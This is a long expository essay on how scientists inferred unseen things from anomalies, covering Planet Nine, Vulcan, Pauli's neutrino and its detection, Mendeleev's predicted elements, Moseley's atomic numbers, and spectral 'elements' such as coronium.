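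The current search for an unseen planet began with a pattern among many orbits, not an error in one planet's predicted position. Beyond Neptune, small icy bodies circle the Sun on very elongated orbits. In 2014 Chad Trujillo and Scott Sheppard noticed that the orbits of the most distant ones seemed to line up. In 2016 Konstantin Batygin and Michael Brown proposed that a planet of about ten Earth masses, now known as Planet Nine, was keeping those orbits aligned.

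The pattern may instead be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from how astronomers gathered the data rather than from the orbits themselves. A body whose orbit has a semi-major axis of 300 AU and a perihelion at 40 AU spends less than 5 per cent of its time within 100 AU of the Sun. Astronomers almost always discover such bodies near perihelion, because they are too faint further out. If telescopes have searched some parts of the sky more than others, the known perihelia will cluster in those parts even if perihelia overall are evenly spread.

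Researchers have tried to correct for this and reached opposite conclusions. *Constraining Planet Nine with Pulsar Timing* (Taylor, Fonseca and Glaser, 2026) summarises the dispute. In 2019 Brown and Batygin modelled the surveys' biases and calculated a 0.2 per cent chance that evenly spread orbits would look so clustered, which they later revised to 0.4 per cent. But the Outer Solar System Origins Survey, whose designers had carefully recorded its biases, found in 2017 that its distant objects were consistent with an even spread. In 2021 Napier and colleagues found no evidence of clustering in three surveys. These negative results don't rule out clustering, because so few objects are known that it could escape notice.

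Siraj, Chyba and Tremaine (2026), in *Measuring Apsidal Clustering*, found a way to remove the telescopes' aim from the calculation. Suppose a survey finds a body in direction λ, and astronomers know its distance and the size and shape of its orbit. The body is either moving towards its perihelion or moving away from it. Its perihelion must therefore lie in one of two directions, λ − φ or λ + φ, where the orbit determines the angle φ. A survey pointed at that spot would have found the body equally easily in both cases. If f(ϖ) measures how strongly the whole population favours the direction ϖ, the probability that the perihelion lies in the direction actually observed is

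f(ϖ) / [f(λ − φ) + f(λ + φ)]

The survey's coverage multiplies every term by the same amount, so it cancels. The remaining question is whether the real perihelia fall on the same side of the sky more often than they would by chance.

With the 21 suitable objects known in 2025, the clustering had a significance of 2.7 sigma. With 25 objects it fell to 1.9, and two of the four new objects caused almost all of the drop. By the usual convention, chance produces a result of 2 sigma or more about one time in twenty. Even 1.9 may be too high, since Siraj and colleagues counted only orbits with a semi-major axis above 160 AU, the cut-off that made the clustering look strongest. They also found that the data narrow the direction of the clustering only to about half the sky, whereas Le Verrier gave Galle a position correct to within a degree.

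Other evidence for a planet does not depend on the clustering. In *Signatures of an Earth-class Planet in the Distant Solar System*, Lykawka, Bernardinelli and Horner (2026) simulated 4.5 billion years of solar system history. Without an extra planet, their models produced far too few bodies on orbits that stay well clear of Neptune, and too few on steeply tilted orbits. The second shortfall is even larger than it appears, because surveys tend to miss tilted orbits and the true number must be higher than the observed one. Adding a planet of two Earth masses with a semi-major axis of 350 to 500 AU, which they call Planet X2, corrected both shortfalls. However, when they ran the results through a simulation of a real survey, the sizes of the orbits did not match the observations. A star that passed close to the young solar system is another possible explanation.

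Alan Stern, who leads NASA's New Horizons mission, says in Cosmic Log's *Scientists lay out a new scenario for seeking out Planet X* (2026) that simulations of planet formation lead astronomers to expect a few bodies the size of Mars or the Earth in the distant solar system. These simulations make some unseen planet more plausible, but they do not support any particular orbit.

At the end of November 2026, nobody had found Planet Nine (Cooper, 2026, *Astronomers uncover new evidence in the hunt for a missing planet*), and no survey had spotted Planet X2. The best prospect is the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which began its ten-year sky survey in 2026. The first annual data release should come about a year after the survey's start, according to *A Framework for Applying the Loeb-Turner α-Slope Test to Archival Photometry* (2026).

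The Rubin Observatory has already announced 2026 ED138, a possible dwarf planet beyond Pluto. *Backward world?* (Whitt, 2026) describes another of its discoveries, a distant body that circles the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets. Neither discovery settles whether there is an undiscovered planet. The survey could settle this by photographing one, or weaken the case for one by finding many more distant orbits that do not line up.

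Taylor and colleagues propose a test that uses pulsars instead of small bodies. Pulsars are spinning stars whose radio pulses arrive at very regular intervals. An unseen planet would accelerate the whole known solar system, so the pulses would arrive slightly early or late depending on the direction they came from. The acceleration alone would give only the planet's mass divided by its distance squared, which leaves the same ambiguity as with Neptune. To determine the orbit, astronomers would also have to measure how quickly the acceleration changes and how that rate itself changes. They have at most sixty years of pulsar data, while Planet Nine would take several thousand years to circle the Sun.

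### What an astronomer could have known in 1860

In 1860 astronomers had no particular reason to expect Newton's law to fail where gravity was strong. It seems natural only in hindsight that a flaw in the law would show up first at Mercury, the planet nearest the Sun, where the Sun's gravity is strongest. In the 1840s some had suspected that the law failed at Uranus, where the Sun's gravity is much weaker. In a passage that Berche and Medina quote, Le Verrier recalled suggestions that the law might lose some of its rigour so far from the Sun. An astronomer who distrusted the law at every extreme would also have doubted that an unseen planet, Neptune, was disturbing Uranus.

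Astronomers at the time could also see that the two residuals differed in shape. The errors in Uranus's position changed over time, which showed when it had lined up with Neptune, but Mercury's excess precession had a single steady rate. From that one number, astronomers could not tell a heavy body from a lighter one closer to Mercury, or either of them from a belt or a change in the law of gravity. This was a reason to be less sure of every explanation, but the steadiness did not count against a planet, since an inner planet that completed several orbits for each of Mercury's would also cause a steady drift.

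The failed transit predictions and empty eclipse photographs were much stronger evidence against Vulcan, but they came later. In 1860 the record still favoured both Newton's law and Le Verrier's method.

A large enough planet should already have been seen, and this is the sign that best survives the test for hindsight. Le Verrier made this argument himself in 1859. On the orbit he later gave Vulcan, the planet would have crossed the face of the Sun once or twice a year on average. Heinrich Schwabe had searched for such a planet on every clear day from 1826 to 1843, and Edward Herrick had looked twice a day since 1847. They would have missed crossings at night or behind cloud, but they should have seen a planet the size of Mercury at least once. Neptune had been much easier to overlook because it was a faint point among thousands of stars.

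This argument could have ruled out a single large planet in 1860, but it could not have led astronomers to the right answer, general relativity, which nobody had yet proposed. The alternatives at the time were a belt of small bodies and a change to Newton's formula. An astronomer could reasonably have concluded that the account of Mercury's motion was missing something and that nobody had a good candidate for what it was. Le Verrier had been close to that position before Lescarbault's letter arrived.

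## The neutrino: energy that went missing in radioactive decay

In the late 1920s physicists again had to decide whether an unseen object or a faulty law explained a discrepancy, this time inside the atom. In beta decay, a radioactive nucleus emits an electron and becomes the nucleus of another element. Some of the energy the nucleus gave up seemed to vanish. Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an undetected particle carried it away, while Niels Bohr proposed that energy is conserved only on average. Pauli was right, and Bohr conceded this twenty years before anyone detected the particle.

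### Why the electrons should have had one energy

If a nucleus at rest splits into exactly two pieces, the conservation of energy and momentum fixes the energy of each piece. *The Weak Force* (2009) gives the sum for beta decay. A nucleus of mass M₁ turns into one of mass M₂ and emits an electron of mass m, whose kinetic energy is

T = (M₁ − M₂ − m)c²

apart from a tiny amount that goes into the recoil of the nucleus. The masses are the same for every nucleus of a given kind, so the electrons should all come out with the same energy. Alpha particles, which some other radioactive nuclei emit, do behave this way.

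Early experiments seemed to agree, but as Franklin explains in *The Prehistory of the Neutrino*, part of the evidence was circular. Physicists assumed that electrons of a single energy would die away exponentially as they passed through metal, so when Heinrich Schmidt saw exponential curves, he concluded that his electrons had one energy, or a few. In 1909 William Wilson tested the assumption with electrons he had selected for their speed and found it false. Single-energy electrons died away linearly, and his calculations showed that a mixture of energies could produce the exponential curve.

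In 1914 James Chadwick counted the electrons directly and found a continuous range of energies with a few sharp peaks on top. Lise Meitner thought that all the electrons left the nucleus with the same energy but lost different amounts on the way out. They might, for example, collide with other electrons in the atom or radiate gamma rays as they crossed its electric field. This was a reasonable defence, because if the measured energies differed from the original ones, physicists could keep the law of conservation of energy without adding a new particle.

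### Measuring the heat

Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested Meitner's explanation in Cambridge in 1927. They sealed a source of radium E, a form of bismuth, inside a calorimeter, which measures heat. Any energy that an electron lost to other atoms on its way out would still warm the calorimeter. If every decay released the same energy, the heat per decay should match the highest electron energy measured, about a million electronvolts (eV). If the electrons already had different energies when they left the nucleus, the heat per decay should match their average energy.

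Radium E decays into polonium, which also gives off heat. Ellis and Wooster used this to their advantage. Each decay of radium E makes one polonium atom, and each polonium atom later emits an alpha particle of known energy, 5.3 million eV. The ratio of the two sources of heat at time *t* is

(heat from radium E) / (heat from polonium) = (Ē / E_α) × (λ_E − λ_P)e^(−λ_E t) / [λ_P(e^(−λ_P t) − e^(−λ_E t))]

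Here Ē is the average energy per decay of radium E, E_α is the alpha particle's energy, and λ_E and λ_P are the decay rates of radium E and polonium. Radium E decays over days and polonium over months, so the change in total heat over time showed how much came from each, leaving Ē as the only unknown.

| Radium E | Energy per decay (eV) |
|---|---|
| Highest electron energy | 1,050,000 |
| Average electron energy, measured by ionisation | 390,000 ± 60,000 |
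| Heat, Ellis and Wooster (1927) | 344,000 ± 40,000 |
| Heat, Meitner and Orthmann (1930) | 337,000 ± 20,000 |

The heat was about a third of what Meitner's explanation required. Her explanation could still have been right if gamma rays had escaped through the calorimeter's walls, a possibility that Ellis and Wooster had raised, according to *James Chadwick* (2020). Meitner and Wilhelm Orthmann repeated the experiment with better equipment, and Brown, in *The idea of the neutrino*, reports that Meitner also showed that no gamma rays were involved. She wrote to Ellis that he was right, adding, "But I do not understand this result at all."

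Meitner had found that energy was missing but could not say what carried it away. The experiments ruled out losses to anything the calorimeter could absorb, and her check ruled out gamma rays, but something unknown could still have carried the energy out through the calorimeter's walls.

### A new particle or a weaker law

Pauli (1930), in *Open letter to the group of radioactive people*, suggested to physicists meeting in Tübingen that nuclei contain light, electrically neutral particles, and that one of them leaves with the electron in each beta decay. The two share a fixed total energy, so the electron's portion can vary. Pauli called the particle a neutron. After Chadwick discovered the much heavier particle now called the neutron, the physicist Enrico Fermi renamed Pauli's particle the neutrino.

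Pauli also wanted to solve a problem with the nuclei of nitrogen and lithium. Physicists believed that nuclei consisted of protons and electrons, so a nitrogen nucleus should contain 14 protons and 7 electrons. Each of these particles has a spin, or built-in angular momentum, of ½, and an odd number of them must have a half-integer total spin, such as ½ or 1½. Nitrogen's 21 particles should therefore have had a half-integer spin, but the measured spin was 1. Nitrogen nuclei also followed the statistics (the rules for whether identical particles can share a state) expected of nuclei with an even number of particles. Adding seven of Pauli's proposed particles would bring the total to 28 and solve both problems.

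This half of the proposal was wrong. A nitrogen nucleus has seven protons and seven of Chadwick's neutrons, which also makes an even number of particles, and it contains no electrons or neutrinos. Arns (2001) notes in *Detecting the Neutrino* that neither Pauli nor Bohr realised at first that the problems needed two separate solutions.

Bohr proposed that a single decay could gain or lose energy as long as the average over many decays balanced. This explained the range of electron energies without a new particle, but it did not by itself explain nitrogen's spin. Bohr expected a new theory of the nucleus to explain that and other puzzles about nuclear electrons. For instance, according to the quantum theory of the time, nothing could hold an electron inside a space as small as a nucleus.

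Another upheaval in physics was plausible when Bohr made his proposal, because quantum mechanics had just replaced the older physics at the scale of atoms, and nuclei are far smaller. But in 1924 he had helped to propose a similar theory for light, and *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota* describes how experiments in Berlin and Chicago refuted it the next year. They showed that energy and momentum balance in each individual collision between light and an electron. That was a reason to doubt the new proposal, though nobody had done the same test inside a nucleus.

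Pauli's idea was awkward because physicists then recognised only two building blocks of matter, the proton and the electron, and were reluctant to add a third. Pauli admitted that if his particle existed, somebody would probably have seen it already. Others found Bohr's alternative worse. *Diagnosing Disagreements* (2019) quotes a letter in which Paul Dirac told Bohr that he would sooner give up the idea that matter consists of separate atoms and electrons than give up the conservation of energy.

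### Telling them apart without the particle

The two proposals led to different predictions for the most energetic electrons. If Pauli was right, no electron could carry more than the full energy released by the nucleus, so the spectrum should stop sharply at that value. If energy balanced only on average, some electrons should carry more than that, and there was no reason to expect a sharp stop. Pauli later said he had considered this test decisive.

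In 1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott argued that the spectrum does have a sharp upper limit, equal to the difference in energy between the original nucleus and the one it becomes. This equality was stronger evidence against Bohr's view than a sharp limit alone. On his view, the difference between the nuclei should have equalled the average electron energy, with gains in some decays cancelling losses in others. If it equalled the maximum, then nearly every decay lost energy and none gained any, so energy did not balance even on average.

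Pauli argued for energy conservation that October at the Solvay Conference, a meeting of leading physicists in Brussels. A process that always loses energy could not run backwards, which he found unacceptable. He also asked why nuclei should strictly conserve electric charge but not energy. These arguments rested on plausibility, but the sharp upper limit on the electrons' energies gave them some support.

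Fermi, who was in the audience, soon produced a full theory. In it, a neutron in the nucleus turns into a proton and creates an electron and a neutrino at that moment, so neither has to exist in the nucleus beforehand. The theory also predicts how many electrons should emerge at each energy. Leaving out a correction for the electric charge of the nucleus, the number with kinetic energy E is proportional to

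p(E + mc²) × (E₀ − E)√[(E₀ − E)² − (m_ν c²)²]

where p and m are the electron's momentum and mass, m_ν is the neutrino's mass, and E₀ is the energy available to the pair beyond the electron's own mass. The first part depends on the electron and the second on the neutrino, which takes whatever energy the electron leaves.

If the neutrino has no mass, the second part becomes (E₀ − E)², and the curve flattens out as it approaches zero. A heavier neutrino would make the curve end earlier and more steeply. Fermi concluded from the measured curves that the mass is either zero or very small compared with the electron's (quoted in *Direct Measurements of Neutrino Mass*, 2021). Physicists still use this method, most recently in the *KATRIN experiment* (2026).

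Bohr's side did not give up at once. At a London conference in 1934, Ellis presented new measurements by W. J. Henderson that pointed to a neutrino of zero mass, but a rival theory by Guido Beck and Kurt Sitte, which did not conserve energy, got as much attention as Fermi's. In 1936 an experiment by Robert Shankland seemed to show that energy and momentum did not balance in individual collisions between light and electrons after all. Peierls (1936), in *Interpretation of Shankland's Experiment*, noted that this would fit Bohr's theory of 1924. Other laboratories repeated the experiment that year and found that energy and momentum did balance.

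Bohr withdrew his doubts in 1936. Brown gives most of the credit to Fermi's theory, which explained beta decay without changing the conservation laws.

### Catching one

Even so, all this evidence came from the decays that the neutrino had been invented to explain. Physicists also measured the recoil of nuclei and found that momentum was missing as well as energy, as it would be if a particle had escaped. But in 1948 the physicist Richard Crane cautioned that the mystery would remain until somebody detected a neutrino at a distance from the nucleus that emitted it.

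Fermi's theory allowed for detecting a neutrino, because the reaction can also absorb one, but this rarely happens. Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a neutrino could cross 10¹⁶ kilometres of solid matter, about a thousand light years, and called detection "absolutely impossible". They had not anticipated nuclear reactors, which emit neutrinos in enormous numbers.

Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan, of the Los Alamos laboratory, first planned to use an atomic bomb, with a detector falling down a shaft about 40 metres away. They switched to a reactor when they realised that they could look for two signals from each neutrino instead of one. The reaction they wanted was

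neutrino + proton → positron + neutron

Strictly, the particle is an antineutrino. The positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, meets an electron almost immediately, and the two annihilate into two gamma rays flying in opposite directions. The neutron wanders for several microseconds until a cadmium nucleus absorbs it and emits a second burst of gamma rays. A pair of flashes with the right energies and delay is unlikely to occur by chance.

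Their first attempt, at Hanford in Washington State in 1953, was inconclusive. They counted 2.55 events a minute with the reactor on and 2.14 with it off, and the difference was only twice its uncertainty. Cosmic rays caused most of the events.

In 1956 they tried again underground at the Savannah River reactor in South Carolina. Two tanks of water containing dissolved cadmium served as targets, between three tanks of liquid that flashed when gamma rays struck it. Over 1,371 hours, including time with the reactor off, Cowan, Reines and colleagues (1956), in *Detection of the Free Neutrino*, found a signal that depended on the reactor's power. In their main set of runs it came to 2.88 ± 0.22 events an hour, about three times the background. They then changed the apparatus to see whether something else could be responsible:

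- They replaced part of the water with heavy water, which halved the number of available protons, and the signal halved.
- They removed the cadmium, and the signal disappeared. When they doubled it instead, the delay between flashes shortened as expected.
- They compared the first flash with the flashes from a known source of positrons, and the energies matched.
- They stacked bags of wet sawdust around the detector, at least 30 inches thick. This would have cut a signal from stray neutrons to about a tenth, but the rate did not fall.

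Reines and Cowan also reported that the rate agreed with theory to within 5 per cent, but this agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The theoretical rate roughly doubled after a discovery in 1957, and when they published a fuller analysis in 1960, their measured value had doubled too. Arns found that they had not known their detector's efficiency well enough to support the original figure. He reads their notebooks as showing that the case for the neutrino rested on the paired flashes and the controls, which the revision did not affect.

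### What a shortfall can reveal

If physicists add up a conserved quantity before and after a decay and the totals differ, the difference belongs to something they have left out. For a single decay of radium E, the missing energy is the upper limit of the electron energy spectrum minus the energy of the emitted electron.

Pauli could infer the particle's other properties from conservation laws and earlier measurements. Electric charge already balanced, so the particle had to be neutral. Atomic weights barely changed, so it had to be light. Beta decay doesn't change the total number of protons and neutrons in a nucleus, so the nucleus's spin can change only by a whole number. The electron has spin ½, so the particle needed a half-integer spin to balance it. The particle had escaped the calorimeter, so it had to pass easily through matter. Pauli had much less room to trade one property against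 another than Le Verrier, who could fit Uranus's orbit with a heavier planet farther away or a lighter one closer in.

At the Solvay Conference, Pauli said that nobody knew whether each decay released one neutral particle or several, since several could carry the same total energy. The shape of the spectrum helped distinguish these possibilities, because dividing the energy among more particles would give a different curve.

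The inference also depends on the law of conservation of energy. If a physicist may always add an invisible particle that carries exactly the missing energy, no measurement of the visible particles can show that energy disappears. Vulcan's supporters had likewise kept Newton's law of gravity by adding unseen matter, and physicists still argue over dark matter on similar grounds. Pauli's particle was more than a way to balance the energy because it also had to produce a sharp upper limit on the electrons' energies, the right shape for their energy spectrum and, eventually, flashes in a tank of water.

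*The Coherence Principle* (2026) tries to quantify the case for Pauli in 1930. It multiplies the odds against a theory by about 2.7 for each established principle the theory breaks. It counts three breaches for Bohr and none for Pauli, so it favours Pauli by about 20 to 1. But in this example the rule has no penalty for inventing a particle, and the same count would have favoured the hypothetical planet Vulcan over a change to the law of gravity.

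Beta decay soon gave physicists a reason not to trust such laws too far. They had assumed that a process and its mirror image follow the same physical laws, a principle called the conservation of parity. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang questioned whether it held in beta decay, and Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues showed that it did not. This was the 1957 discovery that doubled the expected neutrino rate. Because the parity law was wrong, no missing particle could have explained the result away.

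## Missing elements: predictions from gaps in a pattern

In 1869, the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the 63 known elements in a repeating pattern and predicted unknown elements to fill the empty places in it. Unlike the scientists who inferred the existence of Neptune and the neutrino, he had no measurements that disagreed with predictions.

Mendeleev listed the elements in order of atomic weight, the mass of an atom on a scale that puts hydrogen at about 1. Chemically similar elements appeared at intervals, such as lithium (7), sodium (23) and potassium (39), which are all soft metals that react with water. He broke the list into rows so that similar elements stood in the same column. Elements in the same column also shared a formula for their most oxygen-rich oxide, which is R₂O in the first column, RO in the second, R₂O₃ in the third and so on, where R stands for the element.

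Zinc, with an atomic weight of 65, belongs in the second column. The next known element was arsenic, at 75. Mendeleev put it in the fifth column because it behaves like phosphorus and does not resemble aluminium, whose column comes directly after zinc's. That left two empty places, one in aluminium's column and one in silicon's. He called the missing elements eka-aluminium and eka-silicon, from the Sanskrit for "one".

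An empty place can also mean that a known element is in the wrong position. Chemists knew how much oxygen combined with a given mass of indium, but they also needed the oxide's formula to calculate indium's atomic weight. The formula R₂O would make the weight 38, RO would make it 76, and R₂O₃ would make it 114. Potassium already occupied the place near 38, and the second column had no room for 76. The third column had a gap between cadmium (112) and tin (118), so Mendeleev put indium there. He reported in an 1889 London lecture, *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, that measurements of indium's specific heat (the heat needed to warm a given mass by one degree) had confirmed the change.

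Trusting the pattern over the measurements did not always work. Tellurium had a measured weight of 128 and iodine one of about 127, but their chemistry required tellurium to come first. Mendeleev decided that tellurium's true weight lay between 123 and 126, and in 1889 he welcomed a new measurement close to 125, but the old figure was nearly right. According to Lente (2019), in *Where Mendeleev was wrong*, Mendeleev also suggested that tellurium samples contained a heavier, undiscovered element. Le Verrier had similarly protected Newton's law by proposing unseen matter near Mercury.

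### Eka-silicon and germanium

Mendeleev described the missing elements in an 1871 article, *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*. He estimated each property from the element's neighbours in its row and column. If atomic weight rose in equal steps from zinc to arsenic, the two missing elements between them would have weights of 68.3 and 71.7. The midpoint between eka-silicon's column neighbours, silicon (28) and tin (118), is 73. Mendeleev settled on 68 for eka-aluminium and 72 for eka-silicon.

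Mendeleev predicted the densities from atomic volume, which is atomic weight divided by density. Zinc's atomic volume is 9 and arsenic's is 14, and he gave the two missing elements between them, eka-aluminium and eka-silicon, values of 11.5 and 13. Eka-silicon's predicted atomic weight was 72, so its density should be 72 ÷ 13, or about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre.

In 1885 the German chemist Clemens Winkler analysed a new silver ore from a mine in Saxony. He reported in *Germanium, Ge, a New Nonmetallic Element* (1886) that the silver, sulphur and other known components always added up to 6 or 7 per cent less than the whole. After several weeks he found that the rest was a new element, which he named germanium. Scientific American gave its atomic weight as 72.32 from chemical analysis and 72.28 from the wavelengths of its light.

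| Property | Eka-silicon, predicted | Germanium, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 72 | 72.32 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.469 |
| Atomic volume | 13 | 13.2 |
| Density of the chloride (g/cm³) | 1.9 | 1.887 |
| Molecular volume of the chloride | 113 | 113.3 |
| Boiling point of the chloride | a little below 100°C | about 80°C |

Some of this agreement was luck, since the modern figure for germanium's density is 5.32. The predictions were still good, but they helped surprisingly little in recognising the element. Winkler first took germanium for a missing element between antimony and bismuth, and Mendeleev himself suggested that it belonged in a gap in cadmium's column. Two other chemists, Victor von Richter and Lothar Meyer, identified it as eka-silicon, and Winkler's measurements then confirmed this. Winkler remarked "how treacherous it can be to build upon analogies", although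 Mendeleev had predicted the element by analogy.

Eka-aluminium was also found without help from the table. The French chemist Paul Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered it in 1875, when he saw an unfamiliar violet line in the spectrum of material from a zinc ore, and named it gallium. Marshall and Marshall, in *Paul Emile (Francois) Lecoq de Boisbaudran 1838-1912*, report that he credited his own spectroscopy and not Mendeleev's theories. Gallium is better evidence for the table because its discoverer was not trying to fill a gap in it. Mendeleev had predicted a density of 6.0, and the modern value is 5.9. Linda Hall Library's *Paul Emile Lecoq de Boisbaudran* notes that Mendeleev's prediction was more accurate than the discoverer's measurement.

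### The whole record

Historians count Mendeleev's predictions differently. Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev's predictions*, credits him with eight successes: gallium, scandium and germanium, and later technetium, rhenium, polonium, francium and protactinium. Stewart counts as failures five elements with predicted atomic weights between 140 and 175, and two lighter than hydrogen, which do not exist. He quotes Eric Scerri, a historian and philosopher of chemistry, who called a success rate of about half "clearly not outstanding". In a comment on an Oxford University Press blog, Scerri counted 18 predictions and 9 discoveries. Lente, who includes elements that Mendeleev expected but never named, lists 24 predictions, of which 10 came true.

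Stewart objects to counting the five heavier failures separately, because a single mistake caused them all. The rare earths are a run of fifteen elements, from lanthanum to lutetium, so alike that chemists struggled to separate them. In Mendeleev's table, each step along a row normally changed the column and therefore the chemistry, so he had no way to represent a long run of elements that stayed nearly the same. He spread the few rare earths he accepted across ordinary columns, left a large area blank, and treated some of the blanks like the gap below silicon. Eka-caesium, with a predicted atomic weight of 175, should have been a highly reactive metal like caesium. The element with that weight is lutetium, a rare earth.

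In 1871 Mendeleev wrote that the absence of nearly a whole long period could hardly be an accident and probably came from the nature of the elements themselves. He had detected a flaw in his model without identifying it, yet he went on predicting elements in the blank area. He should have been more cautious there, because most of the neighbouring elements were missing too, whereas most of eka-silicon's neighbours were known and well studied. In 1905 the Swiss chemist Alfred Werner moved the rare earths out of the main table into a block of their own.

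The successes may also have mattered less to chemists at the time than the popular story suggests. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, argue that the table's fit with known elements counted as much as its predictions of new ones. They emphasise its corrections of accepted atomic weights. Mendeleev changed beryllium's weight from about 14 to about 9 to fit the table, and later measurements on a gas containing beryllium independently supported the change. Scerri and Worrall hold that a fact supports a theory if nobody used it to construct the theory, whether it was discovered before or after. By that standard, gallium and beryllium both supported the periodic table, but Mercury's orbit did not support Hall's law of gravity.

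### A missing column that left no gap

In the 1890s the British chemist William Ramsay and his colleagues discovered argon, an unreactive gas that makes up about 1 per cent of the air. The clue was a discrepancy found by the physicist Lord Rayleigh, who had measured nitrogen taken from air as about half a per cent denser than nitrogen made from chemicals. The periodic table had given chemists no reason to expect argon.

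Argon did not fit anywhere in the table. Its weight was close to calcium's, and it resembled no known element. Mendeleev first supposed that it was a three-atom form of nitrogen, as ozone is of oxygen. Three nitrogen atoms weigh 42, close to argon's measured weight of about 40. He gave up this explanation when Ramsay's laboratory found helium, neon, krypton and xenon as well. The five gases formed a new column between the elements like chlorine and the metals like sodium, so argon's discovery ended up supporting the table.

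A gap is visible only when other rows have an element in the same column. Here every row lacked its noble gas, so the rows still lined up. The atomic weights were little help because, although they jump by 4 from fluorine to sodium and by 3.5 from chlorine to potassium, they also jump by 5 from indium to tin, where nothing is missing.

Mendeleev then used the new column to make his least successful predictions. In 1904 he proposed two noble gases lighter than hydrogen. One was the ether, the medium that most physicists thought carried light. The other was coronium, a supposed element in the Sun's outer atmosphere, or corona.

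To estimate the ether's atomic weight, Mendeleev compared each noble gas with the next lighter one. Xenon was 1.56 times as heavy as krypton, krypton 2.15 times as heavy as argon, and argon 9.5 times as heavy as helium. Lente reconstructs the rest of the calculation. The ratio rises by 0.59 and then by 7.35, so the second rise is 6.76 larger than the first. If the third rise is larger by the same amount, it is 14.11, and the next ratio is 23.6. Helium's atomic weight is 4, so the ether's would be 4 ÷ 23.6, or 0.17, which Mendeleev took as an upper limit.

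This amounts to fitting a parabola to three points, and a parabola can fit almost any three points exactly. Extended toward heavier elements, the same curve would make radon, the next noble gas after xenon, nearly eight times as heavy as xenon, when it is actually less than twice as heavy. Known elements on both sides of eka-silicon limited the error in predicting it, but there were no known elements lighter than hydrogen to check the curve against.

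### Moseley's count

Atomic weights rise too unevenly to be used to count missing elements. In Mendeleev's table, one element was missing in the jump of 8 from calcium to titanium, two in the jump of 10 from zinc to arsenic, and none in the jump of 5 from indium to tin. The English physicist Henry Moseley found a quantity that rises in nearly equal steps from one element to the next.

Moseley (1913) fired electrons at samples of different elements and measured the X-rays they gave off. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at angles θ that satisfy

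nλ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d is a spacing within the crystal and n is a whole number, so the angle reveals the wavelength. Each element gave a few strong lines. From one element to the next, the square root of a line's frequency rose by almost the same amount. Moseley gave the elements whole numbers N in order, starting with 13 for aluminium. In suitable units, the square root of the frequency was close to N − 1 for one series of lines and N − 7.4 for another. His figures for the second series include these:

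| Element | N | Square root of frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Niobium | 41 | 33.8 |
| Molybdenum | 42 | 34.8 |
| Unknown | 43 | – |
| Ruthenium | 44 | 36.7 |
| Rhodium | 45 | 37.7 |

The step from molybdenum to ruthenium is about twice as large as the others, so exactly one element is missing between them. Moseley found similar double steps at atomic numbers 61 and 75. Atomic numbers also explained why tellurium belongs before iodine even though it is heavier.

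Moseley concluded that "three, and only three" elements remained to be found between aluminium and gold, but there were four. His measurements of erbium (68) and tantalum (73) correctly left four places between them, but he had not measured any of the elements in those places. Another chemist had reported that thulium was really two elements, so Moseley gave it two of the places and gave the others to ytterbium and lutetium. But thulium is a single element, and the fourth place belonged to hafnium, number 72. Mendeleev had overlooked hafnium for a similar reason. In 1871 he had filled its place with lanthanum, whose atomic weight he put at 180 instead of 139.

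Moseley expected the missing elements to be easy to find, because he could predict their X-ray lines. Researchers found hafnium this way in 1923 and rhenium, number 75, in 1925. The other two took much longer because they have no stable form. Physicists made technetium, number 43, in 1937, and promethium, number 61, followed in 1945. Moseley's count showed which places were empty, but not whether a stable element existed to fill each one.

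### Three unexplained lines

Each element gives off light at its own set of wavelengths. A spectral line that matches no known element may therefore come from an unknown one, and astronomers in the 1860s found three candidates.

| Supposed element | Unexplained light | What it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Helium | A yellow line in flames of gas above the Sun's surface (1868) | A new element, which Ramsay found on Earth in 1895 |
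| Nebulium | Green lines from glowing clouds of gas in space (1864) | Oxygen atoms that have lost two electrons |
| Coronium | A green line from the Sun's corona (1869) | Iron atoms that have lost thirteen electrons |

In his 1889 lecture, Mendeleev called helium an "imaginary substance". He thought its spectral line probably came from a known element at a temperature and pressure that nobody had reproduced. This was reasonable, because the brightness of spectral lines does change with conditions. He was wrong about helium, but the same explanation would have been right for nebulium and coronium. But by 1904 he had accepted coronium as a new element.

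In all three cases, the clue was a line in the light from space that matched no spectrum chemists had produced in a laboratory. The line could have come from an unknown element or from a known element under conditions they had not reproduced. Ramsay settled the case of helium by releasing a gas from a uranium mineral and seeing the same yellow line in its spectrum.

Nobody could collect a sample of nebulium, but in 1927 the American physicist Ira Bowen calculated the energy levels of oxygen atoms that had lost two electrons and found that the differences between certain levels matched the green lines. An atom takes so long to emit this light that in an ordinary gas a collision nearly always interrupts it first, but collisions are much rarer in the near vacuum of a nebula. Around 1940 Walter Grotrian and Bengt Edlén similarly traced the coronium line to iron atoms that had lost many of their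 electrons, which happens only in a gas at a million degrees or more. Astronomers had not known that the corona was so much hotter than the Sun's surface, which is below 6,000 degrees.

Moseley's numbering had already made both supposed elements doubtful. Hydrogen is number 1 and helium is number 2, so coronium could not go before hydrogen or between the two. By the 1920s chemists had also filled every other place among the light elements.

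### Blank cells in other tables

Chemists had reason to take the gaps in the periodic table seriously because a regular pattern connected its places. Most tables have no such pattern. Sinclair-Desgagné (2023), in *Mining for Unknown Unknowns*, proposes a way to search them anyway, using Formal Concept Analysis, a branch of mathematics that organises tables of objects and their attributes. His example uses letters, but an electricity company's record of past disruptions could have the same form:

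| | Damages equipment | Blocks roads | Disables the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | × | × | |
| Hacking | | | × |
| Strike | | × | × |

A "concept" here is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, provided that no other object has all those attributes. Storms and strikes form one with "blocks roads". Sinclair-Desgagné's method swaps the crosses and the blanks and then looks for concepts in the reversed table. This one has three:

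- Hacking and strikes do not damage equipment.
- Hacking neither damages equipment nor blocks roads.
- Storms do not disable the control room.

An analyst then asks whether each of these could turn out to be false. Perhaps hackers could damage equipment by overloading a transformer. In Sinclair-Desgagné's version, a later discovery fills only one of the four blanks, the matching cell.

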